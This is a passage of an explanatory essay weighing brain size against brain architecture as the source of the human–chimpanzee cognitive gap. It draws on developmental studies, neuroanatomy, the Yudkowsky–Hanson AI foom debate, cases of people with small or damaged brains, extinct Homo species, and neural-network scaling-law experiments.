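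Children seem to cross a similar threshold. Between the ages of three and five, they begin to predict that someone will look for an object where she wrongly believes it is. In that age range, the number of relations a child can handle at once explains 80% of the age-related variation in success on this task. The threshold isn't sharp, though. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children can handle rules across four items by about five, but they also cite work that puts the ability to handle explicit four-way relations at age eleven.

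The model shows how a difference of degree could produce a difference of kind, but it gives every learner "pair" and "repeat" from the start. A learner without "repeat" would never find the rule, even with enough memory for a thousand items. The example therefore shows that limited memory can hide an ability, but leaves open whether chimpanzees have that ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that all primates share the basic operations, including ordering, repetition and categorisation. It is plausible that all primates have each operation, but less certain that they can all combine them freely.

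The memory a rule requires also depends on how the learner represents it. A learner that remembers only the last letter can predict ABAB perfectly once it has learned that B follows A and A follows B, but it can't apply the pattern to CDCD.

Cantlon and Piantadosi find a precedent in computer science. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of its input's length, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed memory could recognise. With faster growth, it can recognise nested patterns of the kind found in grammar. But the theorem describes how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit. Chimpanzees and people both have finite memories, so the theorem classes both with fixed-memory machines.

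### A new way of combining thoughts

Those who argue that humans differ from chimpanzees in brain design usually name one operation that only humans can perform. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that this operation is reasoning about relations between relations, as in the doghouse analogy. This ability matters for sapience because judging whether a reason supports a belief means thinking about a relation between thoughts.

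Dehaene, the workspace theorist, and his colleagues think people combine symbols into short mental programs. A square, for instance, becomes something like "draw a side, turn a right angle, do this four times". People are better at geometry than other primates. Noam Chomsky proposes a single, simpler operation that joins two elements into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. It joins "ate" to "marshmallows", and then joins "Wendy" to the result. Some supporters of this idea think one mutation produced the operation.

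There is fairly good evidence against a clean break between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" can compare relations, and crows can match some relations too. In an experiment with sequences of symbols, Amazonian adults, American adults and American children all tended to continue the sequences as if they had a nested structure. Macaques did so only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as the macaques on the same task. The children's success depended on their working memory.

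Cantlon and Piantadosi interpret the token result as evidence that humans and chimpanzees differ in capacity, because a symbol represents a whole relation as one item and leaves room for others. But the chimpanzees' brains didn't grow during training. The animals improved because what they learned gave them a new way to use the capacity they already had.

One objection to Chomsky's view is that people are bad at nesting too. Few people can follow "The letter the clerk the judge hired lost arrived" the first time they hear it. His defenders can answer that the operation has no limit, but memory restricts its use. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If limited memory can keep people from using the operation, it can do the same in chimpanzees, so failure on a nesting task doesn't show whether an animal lacks the operation or only the memory to use it.

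### Differences between human neurons and other neurons

Comparing anatomy is a more direct way to look for a new design. *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in humans and mice. Human neurons are sparser, at about 25,700 per cubic millimetre in the temporal cortex against 137,600 in the mouse. Longer dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, compensate for the wider spacing. Human pyramidal cells also have an unusually dense cluster of branches near the cell body.

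To test whether this affects the network, the team built computer models of two layers of cortex from real neuron shapes. They treated two neurons as potentially connected wherever their branches came within two thousandths of a millimetre, then deleted connections at random until both networks were equally dense. They counted groups in which every neuron connects to every other and signals can flow in one overall direction. The human model had about three times as many of these groups as the mouse model, despite having fewer pyramidal cells, and its largest group had 13 neurons, compared with 10 in the mouse model. Enlarging the mouse neurons didn't reproduce the human pattern of connections.

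This is good evidence that human cortex differs from mouse cortex in more than its number of neurons. But Kanari and colleagues warn that the random deletion rules out a direct comparison with real circuits. They also didn't examine chimpanzees. If chimpanzee neurons branch the way human neurons do, the difference from mice is much older than our species and can't explain what sets us apart from other apes.

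In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) argue that mammal brains differ mainly in design. They sort these brains into four levels, each with its own arrangement for sending feedback through the brain: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). In their scheme, rodents learn only from their own experience, while primates can also learn by watching because they have mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal does an action and when it sees the action done. This distinction may be too simple, since even bumblebees can learn by watching.

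Werbos and Wack's evidence for a separate human level comes from ion channels, the pores through which electrical charge enters and leaves a neuron. In nine of ten mammal species that researchers measured, larger neurons had proportionally more channels in their membranes. Human neurons have far fewer of certain channels than this rule predicts, so they use less energy. Werbos and Wack suggest that the human brain uses the saved energy for long-distance wiring. Of the species they describe as following the rule, the macaque is our closest relative, so this change too could have happened before humans and chimpanzees separated.

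The cetacean level relies partly on a disputed neuron count for the pilot whale. Without that count, there is still some unusual anatomy, such as the missing layer IV, but nobody has recorded a whale's brain activity during a complex task. Werbos and Wack say they are ranking architectures, not cognition, so even if their levels are right, a higher level doesn't necessarily bring more intelligence or sapience.

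### What culture adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success to a feedback loop. As useful knowledge accumulated over generations, natural selection favoured people with larger brains who were better at learning from others, and they accumulated more knowledge. On this view, people are not so impressive on their own, and most of what looks like individual intelligence is knowledge learned from others.

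Some changes in ability clearly have no genetic cause. Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points in the twentieth century, far too quickly for evolution to be the cause. Werbos and Wack also describe Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language in his late twenties. He could already plan, but he acquired abstract reasoning about relations along with language. If that report is accurate, an adult with a normal human brain can lack, until he learns a language, the ability that Penn and colleagues regard as the mark of the human mind. One man's history is weak evidence, but it is a serious problem for any theory that the brain's design alone supplies that ability.

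Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people don't become like people. In the comparison between a child and a bonobo, the child's average utterance grew from about 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2 over nine months, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Something about the learner limits how much culture it can absorb. Cantlon and Piantadosi think this limit is again capacity, because learning by watching happens at somebody else's pace and so requires more memory than working something out alone.

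### The argument from evolutionary time

Writers on AI use the same comparison to predict how hard it will be to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and how suddenly it might happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could surpass humans very quickly, set out most of the premises in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the edited *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, they are roughly these:

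1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about five million years ago, which is too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery.
2. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have almost the same areas.
3. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which is probably junk, so the inherited design of the brain must be fairly simple.
4. Humans have science and technology, and chimpanzees are nowhere near having them.
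5. So a small change to a fairly simple design can produce an enormous gain in ability.

The genome premise is partly right. A tenth of 750 megabytes is 600 million bits, and a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or about 170,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify each connection, so they must encode general rules for growth and learning. But a short description can still be hard to discover. As one reader of the transcript pointed out, a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be harder to understand than a far larger file that mostly described parts. Chimpanzees also have a small genome, so we can't infer from genome size what changed in humans.

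The short time since humans and chimpanzees diverged seems to favour the capacity view, because evolution can add neurons simply by letting the embryo produce them for longer. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), nevertheless thinks the differences between the two species are "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so our ancestors would have become human much sooner if scaling up an ape-like brain had been enough. He also argues that five million years was too short for a major redesign, and together the two arguments imply a series of modest improvements to the brain's design.

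The slow growth of the brain during human evolution doesn't show that its design was also improving. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a large head makes birth difficult. A bigger brain might therefore not have evolved until our ancestors had enough food to run it or enough culture to make it worth having.

Yudkowsky has a better argument for linking design with size. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would keep the work constant and shrink the brain. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been beneficial, and some improvements in design must have made additional neurons more valuable. Economists know this effect from lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total. Yudkowsky admits that we can learn almost nothing from his argument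 about how much ability a larger brain would add if its design stayed the same.

### Content, scale or one simple algorithm

Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, accepts that humans far outperform chimpanzees but denies that brain architecture explains it. He argues that culture brings only minor benefits until a species can pass on knowledge precisely enough for it to accumulate, and that language, free hands and a wider range took humans past that threshold. Chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs in human society, but he attributes this to temperament, arguing that most animals refuse orders they can understand.

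Robin Hanson expects advanced AI to owe its abilities mainly to a huge stock of knowledge and computing power, with architecture adding little. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he attributes language and culture to several modest brain improvements, and says that evidence of important architectural differences between humans and other primates would influence him. The findings on dendrites and ion channels don't quite provide that evidence, because they don't cover chimpanzees.

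Yudkowsky takes seriously the idea that the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold a species crosses only once, in which case a still better brain might not bring another gain as large. He doubts that humans are far past it, though, since people can't copy skills directly from one mind to another, as AI systems might. He also notes that four chimpanzees can't compete with one human, although together they have about as much brain tissue. This is evidence against a theory based only on the total amount of brain tissue, but not against Hanson's, because four chimpanzees have no more culture than one.

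The success of deep learning has complicated Hanson's case. In 2011 he was still interested in CYC, a project in which people entered knowledge into a computer by hand. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* argues that Hanson's outlook implied deep learning couldn't work, because he expected intelligence to require custom engineering for many separate skills. Large language models did need an enormous amount of content, as he expected, but they acquired it from text with a general learning method, so he seems to have been wrong about how machines would get it.

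Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI, comes closest to combining capacity with culture in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He describes human brains as standard primate brains, "scaled up a bit" and trained for longer. Language then linked these brains together, so that knowledge no longer died with its owner. He regards this linking as a change that happens only once, and doesn't expect AI to repeat it. A critic replied that if primate brains were already efficient and humans still pulled so far ahead, AI might pull ahead of humans in the same way. Cannell's answer depends on there being no second transition like language, which the human case can't establish.

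Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts much more weight on the algorithm. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), he treats the cortex as a roughly uniform learning system of about 100 million similar units, and calls it the main secret of human intelligence. It must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and without any redesign it took humans from life on the savannah to farming, science and rockets. He infers that researchers could discover a comparably simple algorithm, and that it would work very differently from today's language models.

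In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also argues that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough for an AI with human ability and speed. At most about 100 trillion signals cross a brain's synapses each second. If each takes one arithmetic operation, the total is close to the 83 trillion operations per second that an RTX 4090 card can perform. He estimates that everything a person has learned comes to no more than 100 billion bits, or about 12 gigabytes.

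A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that brains and graphics cards work too differently for this comparison. At any moment most synapses are silent, and a graphics card handles such scattered activity badly. Cannell estimates that a high-end card can access memory only about a trillion times per second. If each signal needs at least one access, the card would run about a hundred times too slowly. Byrnes's figure depends on finding an algorithm that avoids this problem, and no one can check that before the algorithm exists.

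A reader of *Foom and Doom* also objected that a brain needs years of training before it can reason well. Byrnes answered that bright, energetic people will teach themselves whatever they like from a library. The reader replied that some brilliant people have had little schooling, but apparently no feral children have been brilliant, and that even the right algorithm might need centuries to invent a language. Byrnes disagreed, pointing out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language together with no grammatical language to imitate.

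The Nicaraguan case is strong evidence that human brains contribute something of their own to language. It is weaker evidence about science, which people took many thousands of years to develop even after they could speak. Byrnes agrees that an AI would need a suitable place to learn, and suggests some simulated environments and access to the whole internet. He expects this to be easy to provide. He may be right, but only because the internet already contains most of accumulated human culture.

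His argument also explains less about chimpanzees than it first appears to, because a chimpanzee's cortex has much the same structure as a human's. If human intelligence comes from the cortical algorithm, chimpanzees have most of what it requires, and something else has to explain why they don't do science. That could be a larger human cortex, a small change in the algorithm, or a longer childhood among people who talk.

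### Why one event can't separate size from design

Between the last common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans, the number of cortical neurons rose, childhood grew longer, and language and culture appeared. The neurons themselves may also have changed. Because all this happened in a single lineage, supporters of every theory can point out that intelligence increased along with the change they favour.

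If size and design multiply each other's effects, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, better measurements of humans and chimpanzees wouldn't fully settle how much each factor contributed to the difference in ability. For example, suppose ability equals the number of neurons times how efficiently the brain uses them, and both triple. Ability then rises from 1 to 9. If the number of neurons triples first, that adds 2 and the better design then adds 6. If the design improves first, the amounts are reversed. How much of the gain is credited to each factor therefore depends on which changed first, even though the final brain is the same.

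To separate the effects of brain capacity and brain design, researchers would need a brain with a chimpanzee's design and a human's number of neurons, or the reverse. Engineers can build pairs of AI models that differ in only size or only design. For brains, the closest substitutes are extinct human relatives such as *Homo naledi* and living people with unusually small brains.

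## Small brains in living people and in extinct human species

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between IQ and brain volume. Brain volume therefore predicts about 6% of the variation in IQ (the square of the correlation). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation above average, or larger than about 84% of people's, would on average score 3.6 points above the mean of 100.

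The first MRI study of brain size and IQ, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. Estimates fell as samples grew, partly because strong results were easier to publish. Pietschnig and colleagues recalculated the overall correlation under many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. Most reasonable choices gave a figure in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

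Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided publication bias by registering their analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 British adults over 40 and controlled for age, sex, height, social class and genetic ancestry. Brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test, so it accounted for under 4% of the variation in scores. The test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and a rough test makes a correlation look weaker, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Men and tall people had much larger brains but scored only slightly better, which fits the evidence from other mammals that bigger bodies come with extra neurons that may do little for intelligence.

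These percentages don't measure how much thinking depends on brain size. If everyone had the same brain volume, volume would predict none of the differences between people, even if halving it would be disastrous. Healthy adult brains don't vary enough in size to show what happens at a third of the usual volume.

### Is the link causal?

Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) compared siblings in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* to test whether a comfortable upbringing might produce both large brains and high IQ scores. Lee and Morris (2025) report that the sibling with the larger brain also tended to have the higher IQ, so differences between families can't fully explain the link between brain size and IQ.

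Genetic data allow a further test. If a larger brain raises intelligence, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ. But variants that raise IQ needn't enlarge the brain, because they could work in some other way, such as by fine-tuning synapses. Lee and Morris describe a 2020 study in which all 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction as they affected volume. If the directions were random, the chance of that would be about one in 17 million. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction as IQ.

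Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but add that the pattern weakened when larger studies identified more variants for brain size. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

### The student with "virtually no brain"

John Lorber, a British paediatrician, thought people could manage with far less brain than anyone had supposed. He studied people with hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the brain's inner cavities and presses the tissue against the skull. *Long-term memory* retells the 1980 *Science* article that made his work famous. In 60 of his 600 cases, fluid filled 95% of the skull, yet half of those 60 people had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student had about a millimetre of brain tissue where other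 people have 4.5 centimetres, and that he couldn't tell whether the brain weighed 50 grams or 150.

Even 150 grams is only a third of the weight of a chimpanzee's brain. If Lorber was right, human intelligence has almost no minimum brain size, or at least none near the size of an ape's brain.

The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, doubts most of this. Scanners in the 1970s could barely measure a millimetre, and even a healthy cortex is only about two millimetres thick. Hydrocephalus mainly reduces the white matter beneath the cortex, the long fibres that connect brain regions, so a thin layer could still contain most of the cortex's neurons. Hawks also finds the statistics implausible. About half of all people have an IQ above 100 by definition, so Lorber's figure implies that losing nearly all of the space for a brain had no effect on the typical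 patient, yet Lorber called many of the same group severely disabled.

Nobody can check Lorber's claim, because he seems never to have published the data. The essayist Gwern, in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, found no scans of the student and no record of which IQ test he took or when. A 2012 paper by de Oliveira and colleagues seemed to support Lorber, but the journal retracted it. According to *Retraction* (2016), its images were integral to the article but didn't come from the authors' laboratories and weren't properly credited. One of those images often circulates as a scan of Lorber's student, though Gwern points out that its caption described a patient with severe mental and motor impairments.

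The better-documented cases are less dramatic. Alders, Minuzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Volumetric MRI Analysis of a Case of Severe Ventriculomegaly*, mention a French civil servant, a married father of two, who had severe hydrocephalus and an IQ of 75. They also measured the brain of a 60-year-old man whose ventricles filled 52% of his skull and were almost 46 times the usual volume. He still had 72% as much grey matter and 74% as much white matter as four healthy men of similar age, so most of the tissue that seemed to be missing was compressed. His IQ was 79. He spoke two languages and played the guitar well, but he had severe memory problems and had never lived independently.

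### Living with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. This operation, called a hemispherectomy, is better evidence than hydrocephalus because the child certainly loses the use of the tissue. It leaves about 8 billion of the usual 16 billion cortical neurons, which is not many more than the 6 to 7 billion in a chimpanzee, so these patients are the closest we have to humans with a chimpanzee's number of cortical neurons.

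Some of these patients do very well. Hawks cites a girl who lost her left hemisphere at seven and a half, had an IQ of 98 two years later, and later earned As and Bs at school with some help in mathematics. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that two patients in a group of 23 finished university and hold driving licences. Six others had severe cognitive impairments, most of which were present before surgery.

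Typical results are much poorer. Hawks describes a study of 71 children, tested on average five years after surgery. Mean IQ was in the 70s for those whose epilepsy came from a stroke-like injury or from Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation of one hemisphere, and in the 30s for those whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth. In another study, which Gwern cites, only 5 of 24 adult patients had paid work.

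The disease and seizures before surgery contributed to these low scores, along with the loss of a hemisphere. In the study of 71 children, 53 had IQ scores from before and after surgery, and 34 of them changed by less than 15 points, so much of the harm had come before the operation. The large gap between the groups also suggests that the condition of the remaining hemisphere matters a great deal, and that a child with 8 billion well-organised neurons may do far better than one with the same number badly organised.

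When a child loses the left hemisphere, which normally handles most language, the right hemisphere can take over much of it, but not all. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who had a left hemispherotomy between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal within about eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar and at producing words and sentences.

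These patients did not develop from conception with only half a cortex, and they had help from parents, teachers and therapists. Even so, the successful cases show that a person doesn't need 16 billion working cortical neurons to study at university. This is some evidence against the view that humans surpass chimpanzees simply because they have more brain capacity, although a defender of that view can reply that 8 billion cortical neurons is still more than a chimpanzee's 7 billion.

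### Born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum holds roughly 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a person born without one lacks about four-fifths of the normal number. In 2014, Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old Chinese woman born without a cerebellum. She didn't speak clearly until about six or walk until seven, and she still had slurred speech and an unsteady gait. But she understood language, had only mild intellectual impairment, and was married with a child.

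She had lost far more neurons than a hemispherectomy patient does, yet her reasoning was apparently less impaired than that of many such patients. This supports counting cortical neurons rather than all neurons when comparing minds. It also supports part of the case for architecture, since where neurons are and how they connect seem to matter more than how many there are. However, the cerebellum contributes to thought, and she had her whole life to adapt to its absence.

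### Brains that never grew large

In genetic microcephaly, the embryo produces too few neurons and the brain stays small for life. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* (Farcy, Hachour and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main types. The most common comes from mutations in the ASPM gene, which helps dividing cells separate properly. This type roughly halves the volume of the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) but leaves the hippocampus, which is important for memory, close to normal. In 40 patients tested, memory was intact but the mean IQ was 57.5 (range 40 to 82).

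This is some of the best evidence that brain size affects intelligence, because gross malformations of the cortex are rare in these patients. But some regions are reduced much more than others, so an ASPM brain isn't simply a scaled-down normal brain. *Normal early development in siblings with novel compound heterozygous variants in ASPM* also describes two exceptions, siblings who have the condition but normal intelligence.

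Mutations in other genes show how loosely head size and ability can be related:

| Affected gene | Effect on the brain | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| ASPM | Neocortex about half the normal volume; malformations rare | Mean IQ 57.5 (40 people) |
| WDR62 | Small brain, usually with a malformed cortex | Mean IQ 51.8 (11 people) |
| PCNT | Brain and body both extremely small; strokes common | Mean IQ 65, range 38 to 88 (17 people) |
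| PLK4 | Extremely small brain with very few folds | Most cannot speak or sit unaided |

People with PCNT mutations have extremely small heads, yet their mean IQ is higher than the ASPM group's. Farcy and colleagues found no correlation between head size and IQ among them, but 17 people are too few to rule one out. Few researchers have tested language separately in people with microcephaly. Three children with mutations in another gene, CEP152, could read and attend ordinary classes up to the age of 11, some with adjustments, so a very small head doesn't always prevent literacy.

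### Large brains as insurance

In *Commentary on Skoyles on Brain-Expertise*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that such cases call for a different explanation of why human brains grew. He was responding to John Skoyles, who had argued that IQ stops rising with brain size at about 750 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of an early *Homo erectus* brain. Humphrey suggests that the rest is spare capacity. A person can live well with one kidney, but a second is valuable if the first fails. Similarly, extra brain tissue could keep people competent into old age, after injuries and decay have destroyed some of it. Our ancestors had little use for this when few lived past 40. Once they lived longer, families with mentally sound grandparents would have had an advantage.

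In *The Bigger An Animal's Brain, The Greater Its Intelligence* (2014), Humphrey adds that cortical grey matter shrinks by about 15% between the ages of 10 and 20, while mental performance improves. He concludes that a brain's "programming" matters more than its size.

The reserve theory explains why evolution would keep the brain larger than everyday thinking requires, despite the energy it uses. But if spare tissue were useful only in later life, brain volume should predict little about the young, and Pietschnig and colleagues found that it correlates with IQ in children as well as adults. Humphrey also relies heavily on Daniel Lyon, a man with half the normal brain mass and reportedly "nothing defective or peculiar about him". Humphrey infers from this remark that Lyon's language, social skill and consciousness were all normal, but it is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

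### *Homo naledi*

Patients' small brains result from disease or injury, whereas a small-brained human species would have evolved to function with a brain that size. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, close to the time when our own species appeared. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives its brain size as 465 to 610 millilitres, about the size of a gorilla's. If its neurons were packed as densely as those of humans or chimpanzees, its cortex would have held very roughly 5 to 10 billion of them.

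Brains don't fossilise, but a growing brain leaves faint impressions of its folds and blood vessels on the inside of the skull. A cast of that surface is called an endocast. Cofran and colleagues scanned the most complete *H. naledi* skull and used a mirror image of each side to fill gaps in the other. They then placed 935 reference points on the surface and used other skulls to estimate the positions of the 356 that fell on missing bone. They repeated the estimate with 15 different reference shapes. The results differed less from one another than most pairs of modern human endocasts do, so the missing bone probably didn't affect the reconstructed shape much.

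The inferior frontal gyrus is a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe that people use in speaking and in making stone tools. Its grooves are arranged differently in humans than in other apes. In *H. naledi* the fold was enlarged and its grooves looked much like ours. The endocast as a whole was closest in shape to those of Indonesian *Homo erectus*, whose brains were 30 to 80% larger. If this reading is correct, some of the human brain's layout evolved without a human-sized brain.

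But an endocast shows only the outside of the brain, so it can't reveal how many neurons the fold contained or how they were connected. Cofran and colleagues also acknowledge that the frontal region may look wide because of how it sat above the eye sockets, not because that part of the brain had grown.

### Did *Homo naledi* bury its dead?

In *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025) argue that *Homo naledi* deliberately buried its dead in a chamber of the Rising Star cave, about 30 metres underground. When the journal *eLife* published an earlier version in 2023, its reviewers judged the evidence inadequate. They wanted better proof that someone had dug the pits, since bodies can come to rest in natural hollows and later be covered by sediment. The researchers revised the paper but kept their conclusion.

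There is a fairly good case against some of the other explanations for how the *Homo naledi* bodies got into the cave. *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa* argues that the individuals didn't fall in, because remains lie in two separate chambers, neither chamber has a known vertical shaft, and the first contains none of the other large animals that a natural trap would catch. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* adds that a decade of searching has found no way in shorter than 80 metres of difficult passages. It accepts that critics of the burial claim have raised substantive objections, and that nobody has yet reported dates for the charcoal and hearths that might show how *H. naledi* could see in the cave.

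There is better evidence for carrying the dead into a cave than for digging graves, which is a stronger claim. Either would take planning and cooperation, but neither would prove sapience, because people can follow a custom without examining the reasons for it. Cofran and colleagues are also cautious, noting that many animals treat their dead in special ways.

### *Homo floresiensis*

The smallest human brain on record belonged to *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago. The best-preserved skull held a brain of about 420 millilitres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. Some anthropologists first thought the skull came from a modern person with microcephaly, but others later found equally small jaws and teeth on Flores that are about 700,000 years old, which makes that explanation very unlikely.

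Excavators found thousands of stone tools in the same cave, along with the bones of Stegodon, an extinct relative of elephants. Most of the tools are simple flakes struck from larger stones. Making them takes skill and some foresight, but Kanzi, a captive bonobo, also learned to strike flakes. The tools are good evidence that a brain of this size could support a lasting tradition of toolmaking, but they provide almost no evidence about whether their makers could judge their own reasons.

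### How small could a reflective human brain be?

The smallest amount of cortex for which there is good evidence of sapience is about half the human cortex, or 8 billion neurons, because some people with one working hemisphere can study, argue and explain themselves. The true minimum could be much lower. Low IQ scores in people with microcephaly don't establish a limit, since someone with an IQ of 60 may still be able to say why they changed their mind. It would be more informative to give them a version of the two-box test in which chimpanzees revised their beliefs, and ask the reasons for their answers, than to measure their IQ again.

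A single case can refute a claimed minimum brain size for an ability, but only if someone has measured both the brain and the ability properly. Lorber's student would have been decisive if anyone had published the scans. A person with a small brain who lacks the ability is much weaker evidence for a minimum, because disease usually damages a brain's organisation as well as reducing its size. For extinct species, researchers can measure the skull quite accurately but must infer cognitive abilities from bones and stone tools.

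## Experiments that vary the architecture and size of AI models

Engineers can change a neural network's size and design separately. They can build the same design with 100 million parameters and with 1 billion, then train both on the same text. They can also keep the parameter count fixed and replace one kind of layer with another. Disease and upbringing don't confuse the results. But comparisons between designs can still be unfair, because each design has its own best training settings, and one that researchers tune more carefully than another will look better than it is.

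### How error falls with size

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, which researchers call loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. An error of 1.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 18%.

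With plenty of training data, error falls smoothly as a model grows:

error = E + A/N^a

N is the number of parameters. E is the error that would remain even in an infinitely large model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant A determines how much avoidable error a model of a given size has, and the exponent a determines how fast that error falls as parameters are added. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which adds a term, B/D^b, where D is the number of training tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.

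A better architecture can lower A. If a new design halves A, the old design needs 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters to halve A/N^a and match it. That factor is the same for small and large models. A better architecture can also raise a, in which case its advantage grows with size. The table shows how many parameters the old design would need to match the new one in each case.

| Parameters in the new design | Old design's parameters if the new one halves A | Old design's parameters if the new one raises a from 0.34 to 0.40 |
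|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7 million | 11 million |
| 1 billion | 7.7 billion | 39 billion |
| 1 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 131 trillion |

A design can also have a better A and a worse a, in which case it wins when small and loses when large.

### Shape and design

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that varying a model's shape at a fixed parameter count changed its error by only a few per cent. A model with 6 very wide layers had an error within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

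This doesn't contradict the theorems about depth. A 6-layer transformer should lose track of a long shuffle much sooner than a 48-layer one, but ordinary text contains few long shuffles, so they hardly affect the average. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would need about twice as many parameters to cut its error by even 3%.

Bigger design changes matter more. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer gained the most from size, although it wasn't the best design at every size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had slightly lower error than the standard design among the smallest models (2.45 against 2.47) but higher error among the largest (1.55 against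 1.49). The Performer, which uses a substitute for the transformer's attention mechanism that needs less computation, barely improved. Going from about 224 million to 739 million parameters cut its error by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer.

So an engineer who tested only small models could easily pick the wrong design. But Tay and colleagues trained all ten designs for the same number of steps, using a recipe taken from work on transformers. Some of the designs that did worse might have done better with settings tuned for them.

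### Advantages that grow with size

Gundlach and colleagues investigated what had made training more efficient. By an earlier estimate, a 2023 model needed only 1/22,000 of the computing power that a 2012 method would have needed for the same performance. The team started with a small modern transformer and removed the improvements made to its parts since 2017. Together, all the improvements they tested, including better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten, and the gain was much the same at every scale they tried.

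They then compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. This time the gap grew as the target error fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. When they plotted avoidable error against computing power instead of parameters, the exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

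Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the budgets of 2023 and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient, out of a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in doublings of efficiency, the switch accounts for 72% of the total. Most of the rest came from dividing computing power better between parameters and training data, which isn't a change of architecture.

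The size of this gain is much less certain than its direction, because the figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is very roughly 100,000 times larger than that of the biggest training run. If the true gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the measured one, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the curves still match the experiments at the low end.

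The result also isn't evidence against recurrence in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with a modernised LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the modernised LSTM had the lower error for the same computing power. This suggests that recurrence can work well and that the old LSTM implemented it poorly.

The clearest case of a higher exponent comes from chemistry. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Some networks have this symmetry built in, while others learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained both kinds on up to 34 million molecular structures. Networks with the symmetry built in improved faster as computing power grew, and those that represented it in more detail improved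 faster still. Penalising a network during training for violating the symmetry didn't bring the same benefit.

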